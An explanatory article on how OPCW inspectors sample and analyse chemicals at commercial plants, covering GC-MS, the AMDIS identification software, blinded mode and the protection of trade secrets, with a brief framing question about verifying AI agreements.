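# Blinded chemical analysis in OPCW industry inspections, and whether AI verification could work the same way

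## Why do inspectors analyse chemicals at commercial plants, and what do companies fear?

In blinded chemical analysis, an inspector learns only whether a sample contains chemicals listed in a treaty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can use it at commercial chemical plants, where the rest of the sample may reveal trade secrets. Anyone checking an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would face a similar difficulty if they had to read training records or models that developers keep secret.

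The inspections check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. The treaty covers private industry because nearly all the chemicals that go into warfare agents also have peaceful uses, and commercial equipment can make the agents. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, gave the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that can be turned into mustard agent in a single reaction step.

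### Three lists and four kinds of plant

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, and certain key precursors for binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals react to form the agent shortly before use or in flight. These chemicals have little or no commercial use, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine and protective work. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in very large volumes, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now a routine industrial ingredient. Some entries name one compound, while others are generic and cover a whole family of related molecules, as India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention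 explains in *Chemical Industry Inspections*. The lists can change, and the current text of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes changes to Schedule 1 that took effect in June 2020.

The ban covers any toxic chemical that has no legitimate civil use in the quantities produced, including agents not yet invented, so a plant could break the Convention with a chemical that appears on no schedule. The schedules determine which activities companies must report and where inspectors routinely go.

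Companies send their figures each year to a national authority, the government office that handles a state's duties under the Convention, and the authority passes these declarations to the OPCW. Larger sites are open to inspection. Schedule 1 facilities have their own strict regime. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any of the three schedules. The table sets out the rules for the three kinds of site that make up most of commercial industry. It draws on the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) and on the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison of the regimes. The wording on sampling comes from *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014), a presentation by the OPCW's science policy adviser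 and the head of its laboratory.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount that requires a declaration | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Yearly amount that opens the site to inspection | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
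| Notice of a routine inspection | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal maximum length | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Sampling for undeclared scheduled chemicals | "shall" | "may" | "may" |

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment relayed rough estimates that the United States had 200 to 300 plants above the Schedule 2 reporting threshold, about 1,000 above the Schedule 3 threshold and at least 10,000 in the fourth category. Most of the firms that ran them had never had anything to do with weapons.

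### What the sample is for

Part VII of the Verification Annex gives inspectors three specific aims at a Schedule 2 plant. They verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, that the plant's declared quantities are right, and that nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons. They check the quantities mostly through paperwork. OPCW guidance advises plant operators to give an opening briefing with reaction schemes and process diagrams, and to have batch records, waste analyses and a complete list of the chemicals on site ready for review.

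All of that comes from the company under inspection, while a sample gives inspectors evidence that does not depend on the company's account. Many plants, especially those making speciality chemicals, produce different things in the same reactor from one month to the next, and a batch missing from the records could still leave traces in a pipe or a waste tank. Part VII therefore provides for sampling and analysis "to check for the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals", though inspectors take samples on only some visits. The test does not cover how the plant makes its declared product or what unscheduled chemicals are in the reactor.

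Part II of the same annex, also on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rules for sampling and analysis. Plant or government representatives normally take the samples while inspectors watch. Analysis takes place on site where possible, with approved equipment that the inspectors bring. The host may be present and keep a portion of every sample. Inspectors can send samples to outside laboratories if they consider it necessary.

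A separate annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, limits what inspectors may learn and keep. The organisation may require only the minimum information its task needs, inspection teams must work in the least intrusive way that achieves their task, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors also "shall not make any records of information collected incidentally" and unrelated to compliance. These rules are treaty obligations, since the annexes have the same legal force as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. An inspector taking notes by hand can follow the rule on incidental records fairly easily, but the rule is much harder to apply to the instrument that does most of the chemical analysis, because it records data before the relevant information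 is separated from the rest.

### What the instrument records

The OPCW's main analytical tool is gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS), which joins two machines. An automatic syringe injects about a microlitre of liquid, a thousandth of a millilitre, into the gas chromatograph. Heat turns the liquid to vapour, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, thin tube coated on the inside. Compounds cling to the coating to different degrees, so they come out one after another, typically over tens of minutes. A plot of the signal against time, called a chromatogram, shows a row of peaks, ideally one for each compound. Larger peaks generally mean more material.

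As each compound leaves the tube, it enters the mass spectrometer, where a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into charged fragments. The machine sorts the fragments by mass and measures how many there are of each. This pattern is the compound's mass spectrum. A given molecule breaks up in much the same way under the same conditions, so a chemist can identify it by comparing its spectrum with a library of known ones.

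Closely related compounds can have almost identical spectra. Forman and Gregg showed data for two nerve agents from the same family as VX that differ only in the arrangement of one short carbon chain. Their main fragments are identical, and only small differences elsewhere in the spectra distinguish them. However, the two compounds left the chromatograph about forty seconds apart, and such timing provides further evidence of a compound's identity.

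Raw times are a poor thing to put in a library, since they shift with the length of the tube and the speed of heating. Chemists convert them to a retention index. They run a series of straight-chain hydrocarbons through the same instrument and give each a fixed value of 100 times its number of carbon atoms, then place the unknown compound on that scale. In the common version for a steadily heated tube, a compound that emerges at time t, between the hydrocarbons with n and n + 1 carbons, has the index

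100 × [n + (t − t(n)) / (t(n+1) − t(n))]

where t(n) and t(n+1) are the times of the two hydrocarbons. If the 12-carbon hydrocarbon emerges at 10.0 minutes, the 13-carbon one at 11.0 and the unknown at 10.4, the unknown's index is 1240. Another laboratory with the same kind of coating should get a figure close to that, even if its raw times are quite different.

In what Forman and Gregg call survey mode, the analyst does not need to know in advance what to look for, because the spectrometer records full spectra of whatever leaves the tube throughout the run. This works at around one part per million, which they compare to four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel of water. Ricin, a protein on Schedule 1, cannot pass through a gas chromatograph, and neither can most salts, metals and large polymers. But the file from a single run holds a spectrum and a time for nearly everything in the sample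 that vaporises intact and is present in more than trace amounts. A scheduled chemical, if there is one, may account for only one of dozens of peaks.

That breadth is useful because the schedules contain whole families of compounds, and a violator is unlikely to tell inspectors which compound to look for. The reference collection that the OPCW uses for comparison already covered more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals in 2014.

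### What a rival could learn from it

How much a full record reveals depends on where the sample came from. According to Forman and Gregg, samples at industrial sites can be final products, starting materials, intermediates, waste or wipes from reactors and pipes. The final product is usually the least sensitive, because a competitor can often buy it and analyse it. The other samples come from inside the plant, and customers never see them.

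Intermediates, the compounds formed between raw material and product, matter most because a chemist who knows the start and end of a synthesis and can identify two or three of them can often work out the route. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a route with fewer steps or cheaper raw materials among chemical firms' trade secrets. It also listed the source and purity of raw materials, new catalysts, when and in what order chemicals enter the reactor, small changes in temperature or pressure at key steps, and methods of isolating the product.

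A GC-MS file reveals some of these details more readily than others. Solvents are easy to detect and hint at how the firm purifies its product. Trace impurities can point to a particular grade of raw material, perhaps even to a supplier. The metal in a catalyst will not appear, but an organic molecule bound to it might, as might the fragments that molecule leaves behind. The file does not record the reaction's temperature or pressure, so a rival would have to infer them from the by-products, whose proportions often change with the reaction conditions. This takes expert knowledge of the chemistry, which a competitor is likely to have.

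Industry analysts told the Office of Technology Assessment that residue from a valve or seal could also reveal unrelated products made on the same equipment. An inspector checking a declared Schedule 2 chemical might, for example, find traces of the firm's unreleased pesticide.

None of this is a complete recipe, and one file contains no yields, flow rates, prices or customer lists. But partial information can still be valuable in this industry, because the basic methods for most bulk chemicals are public and firms compete on small advantages in efficiency, cost or purity. Speciality products involve larger sums. By the agency's figures, a new pesticide took about ten years and $25 million to develop and test, and each new drug of the 1980s had cost roughly $194 million by the time it reached the market.

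### How serious was the threat?

The Office of Technology Assessment's study, published in August 1993 as the US government prepared to put the Convention to the Senate, named the loss of trade secrets as the industry's main worry about inspections. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, had nevertheless supported a global ban on chemical weapons since 1978. In 1991 it and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to open a much wider range of plants to inspection, on the understanding that the procedures would let companies protect their business information.

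American firms were used to inspectors, but those inspectors answered to American law. The new teams would be multinational and might include people from competing countries, and many of the inspectors would need experience in the chemical industry to do the job. Some analysts also worried that a hidden memory chip in the instruments could store the raw data from every sample for someone to read later.

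Remedies after a leak looked weak. A firm might discover the theft only when a foreign rival began to sell a similar product more cheaply, and it would then have to trace the leak to one member of an inspection team. The Convention provides no compensation for lost secrets, and the Confidentiality Annex says that the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. The Director-General can discipline an inspector or, in serious cases, waive the inspector's immunity, but neither step restores secrecy. For a small company that depends on one process, the only protection worth much is to keep the information from leaving the plant.

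The evidence that inspections would leak secrets was weaker than the concern about it. The agency cited a 1992 survey on industrial espionage in which eight of eleven chemical companies reported attempts to take proprietary information. But only 246 of the 5,000 firms contacted across all industries had replied, and the agency noted that victims were more likely to answer. A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested the risk more directly. A Monsanto engineer who did not know the site joined the inspectors with orders to gather whatever would help a competitor. By looking at the equipment and auditing records, he learned enough to save a rival significant development time. However, he had two and a half days for the task, no ordinary inspection duties, and looser supervision than the rest of the team. Because he relied on what he saw and read, his success is little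 evidence of what chemical samples would reveal.

The agency concluded that inspections might add only slightly to an existing threat, since bribing or hiring an employee would almost certainly be easier than planting a spy on an inspection team. It also noted that no member country or plant operator had ever complained to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, about compromised trade secrets. That record is reassuring about inspectors in general, but a company with a valuable process could still reasonably worry about being the first case.

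The case for caution about sampling rests more on what the instrument records than on past thefts. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, inspectors need to determine only whether the sample contains a scheduled chemical that the company did not declare. But the GC-MS run they use for this also produces a file of data on the solvents, intermediates and by-products in the sample. An inspector with ordinary software and a general spectral library could identify many of them in an afternoon.

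## How does blinded mode turn a full measurement into a short list?

Before the Convention took effect, a Preparatory Commission drew up the inspection procedures. The Commission's experts wanted analytical equipment that would identify and record the chemicals relevant to an inspection but suppress "the indication and recording of the detection of chemicals and other information unrelated" to the inspection. *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis* (1996) quotes this requirement and describes an attempt to meet it, then unfinished, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

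The software that the OPCW adopted came from another government laboratory, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's 2013 account, analysts previously had to search GC-MS files for chemical agents by hand, and the risk to trade secrets was a critical issue for the United States and many other countries in deciding whether to accept the treaty. In 1995, NIST scientist Steve Stein began work on a program to automate the search, the Automated Mass Spectral Deconvolution and Identification System (AMDIS). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, funded the work.

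*AMDIS*, by Mallard, Stein and Toropov, reports that NIST designed the program to work without input from an analyst so that sensitive business information in a process stream would stay protected. A program that needed a chemist to settle doubtful cases would have to show the chemist the data. In *An Integrated Method for Spectrum Extraction and Compound Identification from GC/MS Data*, Stein aimed for a method that would perform about as well as a chemist who knows nothing in advance about what the sample contains.

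The OPCW formally accepted AMDIS for inspections after the treaty took effect in 1997. NIST also distributes the program for free, and chemists in fields such as environmental analysis use it with all its displays switched on. Anyone can use the public version to see how the method works, but an inspector in blinded mode sees much less.

### Separating the compounds

A mass spectrometer used with a gas chromatograph typically records a complete spectrum about once a second. The file is in effect a large table, with a row for each spectrum, a column for each fragment mass and a signal strength in every cell. In real mixtures, compounds leave the chromatograph at overlapping times, and material from the tube's coating and dirt in the instrument add further signals. A single row can therefore mix fragments from several sources, which makes it a poor match for any library spectrum.

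AMDIS does this in four steps: noise analysis, component perception, deconvolution and identification. The first three produce clean spectra, and only the fourth uses a library.

Noise analysis measures how much the signal jitters by chance. The detector counts ions, and the random variation in such a count grows with the square root of its size. Stein defines a noise factor for each file:

noise factor = average random deviation / √signal

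To estimate the noise factor, AMDIS cuts the signal at each fragment mass into segments of 13 scans. It keeps a segment only if the signal crosses the segment's average at least seven times. A signal that rises and falls with a real compound crosses its average less often, so the remaining segments are mostly noise. AMDIS calculates a noise factor for each of them and takes the median. If the factor is 1 and the signal is 100, chance typically moves the signal by about 10. AMDIS then ignores a peak of that height unless it rises at least four times that amount, or 40, above its baseline. Earlier software lacked such a rule and had trouble telling weak compounds from noise.

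Component perception finds when compounds leave the tube. The signals from one compound's fragments rise and fall together because the fragments come from the same molecules, so AMDIS looks for fragment signals that peak at the same time. Many instruments sweep through the range of masses during each scan and so measure light and heavy fragments at slightly different moments. AMDIS first corrects for these differences, then fits a curve through the top of each peak to time it to a tenth of a scan. Where enough sharp peaks coincide, it registers a component, which is usually a single compound. It adds up the sharpest of those fragment signals to get the component's shape over time.

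Deconvolution uses this shape to decide which fragments belong to the component. For each fragment mass, the program finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the equation

A(n) = a + b × n + c × M(n)

where A(n) is the measured signal at scan n and M(n) is the height of the component's shape at that scan. The terms a and b × n describe a background that is steady or drifts slowly. The value of c shows how much of the signal rises and falls with the component. By repeating the fit for every mass, AMDIS builds up a spectrum of that component alone. If another compound overlaps with it, the program can add the other compound's shape to the equation as an extra term, for up to two neighbours.

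For a strong signal, AMDIS flags a fragment as uncertain if more than about 20 per cent of the fragment's signal does not fit the component's shape, and discards it if the mismatch is above 60 per cent. Subtracting a neighbouring component's signal can delete real fragments, for example when two closely related compounds overlap. AMDIS therefore keeps a second spectrum without the subtraction and compares both spectra with the library.

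Stein tested the method on a file in which three halogenated compounds had left the tube within about four seconds of one another. They looked like a single peak on the overall plot, but AMDIS separated and correctly identified all three. He also added small amounts of chemical agents and related compounds to commercially available contaminated soils, and compared AMDIS with a conventional manual analysis. With a passing score of 80 out of 100, AMDIS reported 45 identifications and the manual method 34, though the two methods used different scoring programs, so the totals are not strictly comparable. A clearer difference appeared in a soil full of pesticides and phosphates, where AMDIS found sarin that the manual method missed. A huge peak from another compound covered the sarin, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the signal at its strongest point.

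Mallard and colleagues show the same ability with cardamom oil that contained very low levels of pesticides. AMDIS extracted 341 components from the file, while the software supplied with a typical instrument might have found 50. It identified the pesticides and traces of caffeine, whose signal was far too small to notice on the full plot. The process took a few minutes, compared with hours for a chemist working by hand.

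That example would do little to reassure a company worried about trade secrets. By the end of the third step, AMDIS has separated the measurement into clean spectra, including those of minor components that an inspector might have overlooked. Anyone who could search those spectra against a general library would learn more about the sample than they could from the raw file. All the protection comes from the choice of library in the fourth step and the settings that control what the operator sees afterwards.

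### Scoring a match

To identify a component, AMDIS compares its spectrum with each spectrum in the library. A spectrum is a list of intensities, one for each fragment mass. You can think of this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each mass. Two spectra with the same relative intensities point in the same direction, even if one signal is much stronger. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have no fragments in common.

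Mallard and Reed (1997), in *AMDIS — User Guide*, the manual for the public version, describe the program's match factors as cosines of this kind, on a scale that runs to 100. The simplest version is

match = 100 × Σ(u × r) / √(Σu² × Σr²)

where u is the measured intensity at a given mass, r is the intensity in the library spectrum at the same mass, and Σ means the sum over all masses. The main score, which they call the weighted match, makes the same comparison after adjusting the intensities so that the more informative fragments count for more.

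The program also calculates a reverse match, which ignores any measured fragment that does not appear in the library spectrum. This helps when an impurity has contaminated the measurement. But it would cause false identifications if used alone, because a compound with only a few fragments can seem to be present in the spectrum of a more complicated one. AMDIS combines the two scores, counting the weighted match for 70 per cent and the reverse match for 30 per cent.

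Suppose someone searches for caffeine in a drink. The example below uses invented intensities and only three fragments, whereas a real spectrum has dozens.

| Fragment | Caffeine in the library | Measured component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85 |
| B | 50 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 82 |

Over all three fragments, the formula gives a match of 78. The reverse match leaves out fragment C, which the library spectrum does not contain, and comes to 92. Without any special weighting of the fragments, the combined score is

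0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 92 = 82.2

AMDIS then corrects this score, and one correction uses the time at which the component left the chromatograph. If the library contains a retention index for the compound, the program can compare it with the measured index and subtract a penalty that depends on the difference, up to a maximum set by the user. If the measured index is far enough from caffeine's for a 5-point penalty, the score falls to 77.2. By default the program reports only matches of 80 or more, so caffeine would not appear in the results, even though its spectrum alone would have passed.

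The example leaves out several smaller corrections. AMDIS multiplies the score by 0.94 if a component has only three reliable fragments and by 0.75 if it has only one, since short spectra are easy to match by accident. It takes off two points for each neighbour it had to subtract. When one fragment dominates a spectrum, it reduces that fragment's influence so that the smaller ones count. Stein arrived at most of these rules by running the program on 43,006 data files, mainly from environmental tests, and checking whether a human evaluator would agree with its high-scoring matches.

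He concluded from results for common compounds that scores above 80 are reliable, scores in the 70s are often correct, and scores in the 60s are very uncertain. A score of 77.2 could therefore easily be a true match. Someone using the public version could lower the threshold so that caffeine appeared with a question mark beside its name, then compare the two spectra by eye. An operator in blinded mode cannot compare the spectra and has to rely more on the score. False matches are also possible. Mallard, in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, noted long-standing concern that unscheduled chemicals with similar spectra could trigger false alarms.

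### The target list

This scoring is not specific to chemical weapons. AMDIS can find pesticides or nerve agents, depending on what its library contains. Because the software can report only what is in the library, whoever controls the library's contents decides what an inspector can learn in blinded mode.

The library used in inspections is an extract from the OPCW Central Analytical Database (OCAD), as Stefan Mogl of the OPCW described in his chapter of Mesilaakso (2005), *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis*. The database holds mass spectra and retention indices, which the portable GC-MS can use, and infrared and nuclear magnetic resonance spectra for other instruments. According to the OPCW, it covered more than 1,000 scheduled chemicals in 2003. The total had passed 5,000 by 2014, and the OPCW has continued to evaluate new data since. The database still covers only a small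 part of the chemical families on the schedules, some of which have hundreds of thousands of possible members.

The first spectral libraries for AMDIS were so limited that the OPCW set up a Validation Group of specialists in the different analytical techniques to check new data. Under the group's procedures (OPCW, 2024), a laboratory submits its measurements with details of the chemical, the instrument and the conditions. At least three evaluators with experience of the technique review each entry and comment in writing, then discuss any differences at a meeting, where they must reach a consensus. If the data pass, the group proposes them to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council, a body of member states, to approve their inclusion.

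Evaluators discard a mass spectrum if it contains fragments that they cannot explain and that do not appear in spectra of the same or similar chemicals. They also check its isotope pattern. Many elements occur naturally in forms with slightly different masses, so a fragment normally produces a small cluster of peaks whose relative heights chemists can calculate. In one of the OPCW's examples, a companion peak should be 4.2 per cent of the height of the main one, but the laboratory measured 6.1 per cent. The difference exceeds the permitted one percentage point, which is enough to reject the whole spectrum.

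Each retention index needs support from an independent measurement or from the pattern in a series of related chemicals. Two independent measurements of the same compound should normally agree to within about 20 units. The group does not accept a mass spectrum without a retention index unless it is impossible to obtain one. Without an index, AMDIS could not use timing to check a match.

Errors can still get through, and the procedures include a way to report incorrect or poor data. The OPCW can easily remove a bad entry if the database has others for the same chemical, but if it is the only one, a laboratory should measure the chemical again as a priority. Such errors are a particular problem in blinded mode because the operator cannot check the sample's raw data for signs that a library entry is wrong.

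The OCAD includes unscheduled chemicals as well as scheduled ones, and a 2018 report from the OPCW's Validation Group put forward validated data on both. *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* (Thränert and Tucker, 2007) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers had recommended adding unscheduled chemicals that someone might use as weapons, and others that an instrument might confuse with scheduled chemicals. Both additions have a good technical case. For a plant owner, though, each unscheduled entry is another chemical that the software could name if it were in the library on site. The owner's risk of disclosure depends on the extract loaded onto the instrument, which may be narrower than the database.

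### What blinding hides

The OPCW's instrument has two modes. In open mode it works like a standard GC-MS, and the inspector can see the full data. In blinded mode, as Mogl defines it, it displays only information about chemicals in the sample that are relevant to deciding whether scheduled chemicals are present. The software can search only the extract from the OCAD, so it does not name the solvents, intermediates and by-products.

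A blinding feature in the program that runs the instrument and an AMDIS add-on called the negotiation module both restrict what the operator sees, and they can work separately or together. When the team sets up the equipment, it uses the negotiation module to install the target library and choose a security level. Each higher level leaves less in the processed data and gives the operator less access to it, so two inspections in blinded mode could reveal different amounts. Mogl was describing the Bruker instrument that the OPCW was then replacing, and he warned that the arrangement might change with the new one.

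In Thränert and Tucker's simpler account, blinded mode prevents the operator from "seeing and recording the raw data" and shows the names of any scheduled chemicals that match the database. The point about seeing agrees with Mogl's description, but the instrument must still record the full data somewhere, at least while AMDIS is working. AMDIS estimates the noise factor from the entire run and finds each component by comparing neighbouring scans.

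Mogl's chapter also indicates that the data are stored on the removable hard disk from which the GC-MS runs. The host country may keep this disk at the end of the inspection so that it retains all the data the instrument has produced. Thränert and Tucker's statement most plausibly means that the operator cannot make a personal record of the raw data, even though the machine has one. If so, a full record of the company's sample exists during the inspection, and its secrecy depends on the software's access controls and on who holds the disk.

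This is also compatible with the Preparatory Commission's requirement, though only on a narrow reading. The experts wanted to suppress any record that the equipment had detected unrelated chemicals. A raw file contains signal strengths, not chemical names, so one could argue that it records no detections. A company would care less about that distinction, since the chemicals are easy to identify from the file.

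The details that accompany a match can also be revealing. Mallard and Reed list many figures that users of the public version can display for each identified compound, along with its measured and library spectra. Two of these give information about the rest of the sample, though neither identifies an unscheduled chemical. The first, purity, is the compound's share of the total signal when its own signal is strongest. A low value means that something else came out of the tube at the same time. The second compares the amount of the compound with the total signal for the whole run, which gives a rough idea of how much other material the sample contains.

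These displays come from the free program and can't be assumed to match the OPCW's blinded configuration, where the security level determines how much processed data remains visible. Thränert and Tucker mention only the names of matching chemicals as output. Showing only names reveals the least, but it gives an inspector little way to judge whether a match is strong or barely above the threshold.

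Open mode removes these limits. NIST says that every inspection team that does chemical analysis takes a copy of NIST's general mass spectral library and search program in case they are needed. With these, an inspector who has the full data can try to identify a component that matches nothing on the schedules. The OPCW reported that by 2008 its teams had used their equipment in both open and blinded mode during inspections of Schedule 2 plants.

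## What happens to a sample on site, and who sees what?

Blinded mode controls what appears on one screen, but a trade secret could also leak at any stage before or after the analysis. Beforehand, the company, the national authority and the inspectors have to agree where to take the sample from, and someone has to collect it, divide it and prepare it for the instrument. Afterwards, the inspectors write up the result, and someone has to deal with the data left on the machine.

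The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that host inspections, describes most of the procedure from the plant's side. A poster from the OPCW laboratory, from about 2014, gives more detail on the chemistry. The table shows what each party can see when the team uses blinded mode.

| Stage | Plant staff | National authority | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
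| Agreeing where to sample | The whole process | Whatever the plant shows the inspectors, plus concerns it raises in private | The opening briefing, the site and the records |
| Collection | Take the sample | Watches | Watch |
| Splitting and preparation | Already know what the sample should contain | Can watch, and receives one portion | Handle the other seven portions |
| GC-MS run | No more than the operator sees | Can watch the same screen | Matches to scheduled chemicals |
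| Report | The draft and a signed copy | The draft and a signed copy | Write it and keep a signed copy |
| Departure | Decide whether other documents may leave | Checks drives and papers | Take what the plant has agreed to release |

### Agreeing where to sample

A routine inspection team has two to four members, and the OPCW usually adds two more to do the analysis when it plans to take samples. It sends the instruments straight to the plant, and the national authority inspects them there instead of at the airport, as it does on other visits. The authority checks the equipment against a list of items that the member states have approved, according to the American Chemical Society's *CW Inspections*.

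The UK authority's staff stay on site throughout. They are usually two officials from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and a technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down. The adviser is particularly useful when the inspectors take samples, since the officials may not be able to judge whether a given test is necessary. *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014) lists the adviser's employer among the outside laboratories that the OPCW has designated to analyse samples, so it also knows the OPCW's methods.

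Inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant's processes, because companies do not declare them to the OPCW, but they learn a good deal on site. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) have spaces for a Schedule 2 plant's chemical reactions, main equipment and sampling points, and for a block diagram of the process. If the plant produces a Schedule 2 chemical, the inspectors also list the raw materials.

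Blinded mode can therefore protect the other contents of the sample, but not the basic chemistry of the declared product, which inspectors have to record anyway. Inspectors usually also see the plant's list of chemicals, but this reveals less than a measurement because it does not show which chemicals occur together in a particular reactor, in what proportions, or with which impurities.

The inspectors explain what equipment they propose to use, and all three parties agree where and when to take samples. A company would usually prefer to hand over its final product, while an inspector looking for traces of an undeclared batch has more reason to ask for waste or a wipe from the inside of a pipe. The company can raise its concerns with the authority, which will try to resolve them or make other arrangements. But a member state cannot refuse sampling altogether, so the discussion is about how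 and where it happens.

### From the plant to the instrument

Plant staff take the sample, because inspectors do not operate a site's equipment and the staff know how to open a valve or a drum there safely. The staff follow the plant's own procedures while the inspectors and the authority watch. In a challenge inspection, which one state can request if it suspects another of breaking the Convention, the inspectors collect the samples instead. No state had requested a challenge inspection when the UK government published its guide.

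Staff at the inspected site normally take the sample themselves. If they filled the bottle from the wrong tank, even a perfect analysis would give a misleading result. Blinding makes such an error harder to detect, because an inspector who can see only scheduled chemicals cannot check whether the other contents match the tank on the label. The inspectors therefore have to watch where the sample comes from as well as what happens to the bottle.

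According to the OPCW, an inspection team usually takes only 250 ml of a watery liquid, 5 ml of an organic liquid or 10 g of a bulk solid. For equipment surfaces, it uses one wipe for each solvent, and can scrape material from paint, rubber or wood. If the team suspects an undiluted warfare agent, it dilutes the sample at the collection point before storing it. Even 5 ml, about a teaspoon, is in principle enough for thousands of runs on the instrument, since each uses only about a microlitre.

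The inspectors then divide the sample into eight portions:

- One goes to the inspected state as a reference sample.
- Two are for analysis on site.
- Five stay in reserve in case the OPCW needs analysis elsewhere.

The state can test the reference portion if it doubts the inspectors' result. The national authority holds this portion, so its own chemists could also use it to identify everything in the sample. The five reserve portions are more sensitive because they could go abroad, and the software on the inspectors' instrument doesn't restrict what another laboratory can measure.

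The team leader can recommend off-site analysis to the OPCW's Director-General. If the analysis goes ahead, the OPCW sends portions of the sample to at least two independent laboratories. In May 2014 it had 21 designated laboratories in 17 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. A company that trusts the two inspectors at the instrument might still be uneasy about some of these laboratories receiving its sample.

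The UK government treats sending samples to a designated laboratory as a last resort. If the plant has no suitable laboratory, the authority first looks for another place to do the analysis. Samples may go to a designated laboratory only if the authority finds nowhere else and agrees to send them. However, the Convention allows inspectors to send samples away when they consider it necessary. The UK's account probably describes how it expects both sides to cooperate, so a company can't rely on it as a guaranteed veto.

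The inspectors need about 20 square metres of laboratory space, ideally at the plant or close by, with desks, electricity, water and preferably a fume cupboard, although the team can bring its own. According to Gregg, the instrument's main drawbacks are its bulk, long set-up and slow sample preparation. The equipment may have to stay on overnight, and the chemists have to keep calibrating it with a test mixture from the OPCW. All this has to fit within the normal 96-hour limit.

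Most samples are too complex to inject as they are, so the chemists first extract the compounds of interest, usually with dichloromethane, water or a mixture of triethylamine and methanol. Lewisites, a group of arsenic-based blister agents, need a different procedure. Extraction leaves behind whatever the solvent doesn't dissolve, so the instrument never measures it. This offers little protection for trade secrets, though, because many ordinary industrial chemicals dissolve in the same solvents as scheduled ones.

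The inspectors inject the extract into the GC-MS, and AMDIS, running on a connected laptop, checks the data against the target library. Gregg showed diplomats a results screen listing the chemicals that AMDIS had identified from the OCAD, with information on the analysis and on each identification. An inspector with a screen like this would see more than the name of a chemical.

In blinded mode, nobody in the room sees the rest of the data. The plant's staff already know roughly what is in the sample, so they lose nothing by not seeing it. The authority's adviser can watch the inspectors work but sees no more of the results than they do. In open mode, the adviser can watch the inspectors search general libraries, so a company's secrets could also reach officials of its own government. In the UK, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 is a crime,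 with a few defined exceptions.

### Who asks for blinded mode?

The company requests blinded mode. The OPCW says that "some businesses or companies" require it to protect trade secrets, and that it may limit how fully a chemist can characterise a sample. The best time to decide whether to use it is during the discussion of equipment and sampling points, before the team sets up the instrument, because a company gains little from blinding that starts after the inspectors have seen the data.

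The UK guide's section on sampling does not mention blinded mode. It describes sampling as a test for scheduled chemicals and says companies can agree the arrangements with the inspectors. A firm that had never hosted such an inspection might not know it could ask for a restricted display unless the authority told it.

The company should also ask which other instruments the team plans to use. Gregg presented five available to the OPCW: a transportable GC-MS, a smaller mobile GC-MS, two infrared spectrometers and a handheld Raman spectrometer, which identifies chemicals from the way they scatter laser light. Only the transportable GC-MS could run in blinded mode. The Raman device needs no sample preparation and can take a reading through glass, so an inspector could use it on a bottle whose contents the company had blinded. It would reveal less about a mixture, since the infrared and Raman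 instruments work best on pure chemicals and are less sensitive than GC-MS. The smaller GC-MS is a more obvious gap in the company's protection, because it separates mixtures as the transportable one does.

American rules are narrower by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is part of the US Department of Commerce and leads inspections at most industrial sites, requires a facility to provide a sample when the Convention calls for one. Under the 2021 edition of its regulations, analysis is "restricted to verifying the absence of undeclared scheduled chemicals" unless the parties agree otherwise after consulting the facility's representative.

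In the UK, a company that wants blinded mode has to raise the subject itself, because the company and the authority negotiate the arrangements for each inspection. The guide warns firms to use protective measures sparingly. If a plant routinely covers equipment or withholds papers, the inspectors may suspect that it is hiding something and ask for more information. A request for blinded mode could give the same impression, although the guide's warning is not specifically about sampling. An American company does not have to single itself out with a request, because the limit applies to every facility.

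The American rule limits the purpose of the analysis but does not require any particular software. Inspectors could run the GC-MS in open mode, look only for scheduled chemicals and argue that they had followed the rule, even though the solvents and by-products had appeared on the screen. Blinded mode is a more dependable way to achieve the rule's apparent aim. The rule also provides for consultation with the facility's representative, which is weaker than a right to refuse a wider analysis.

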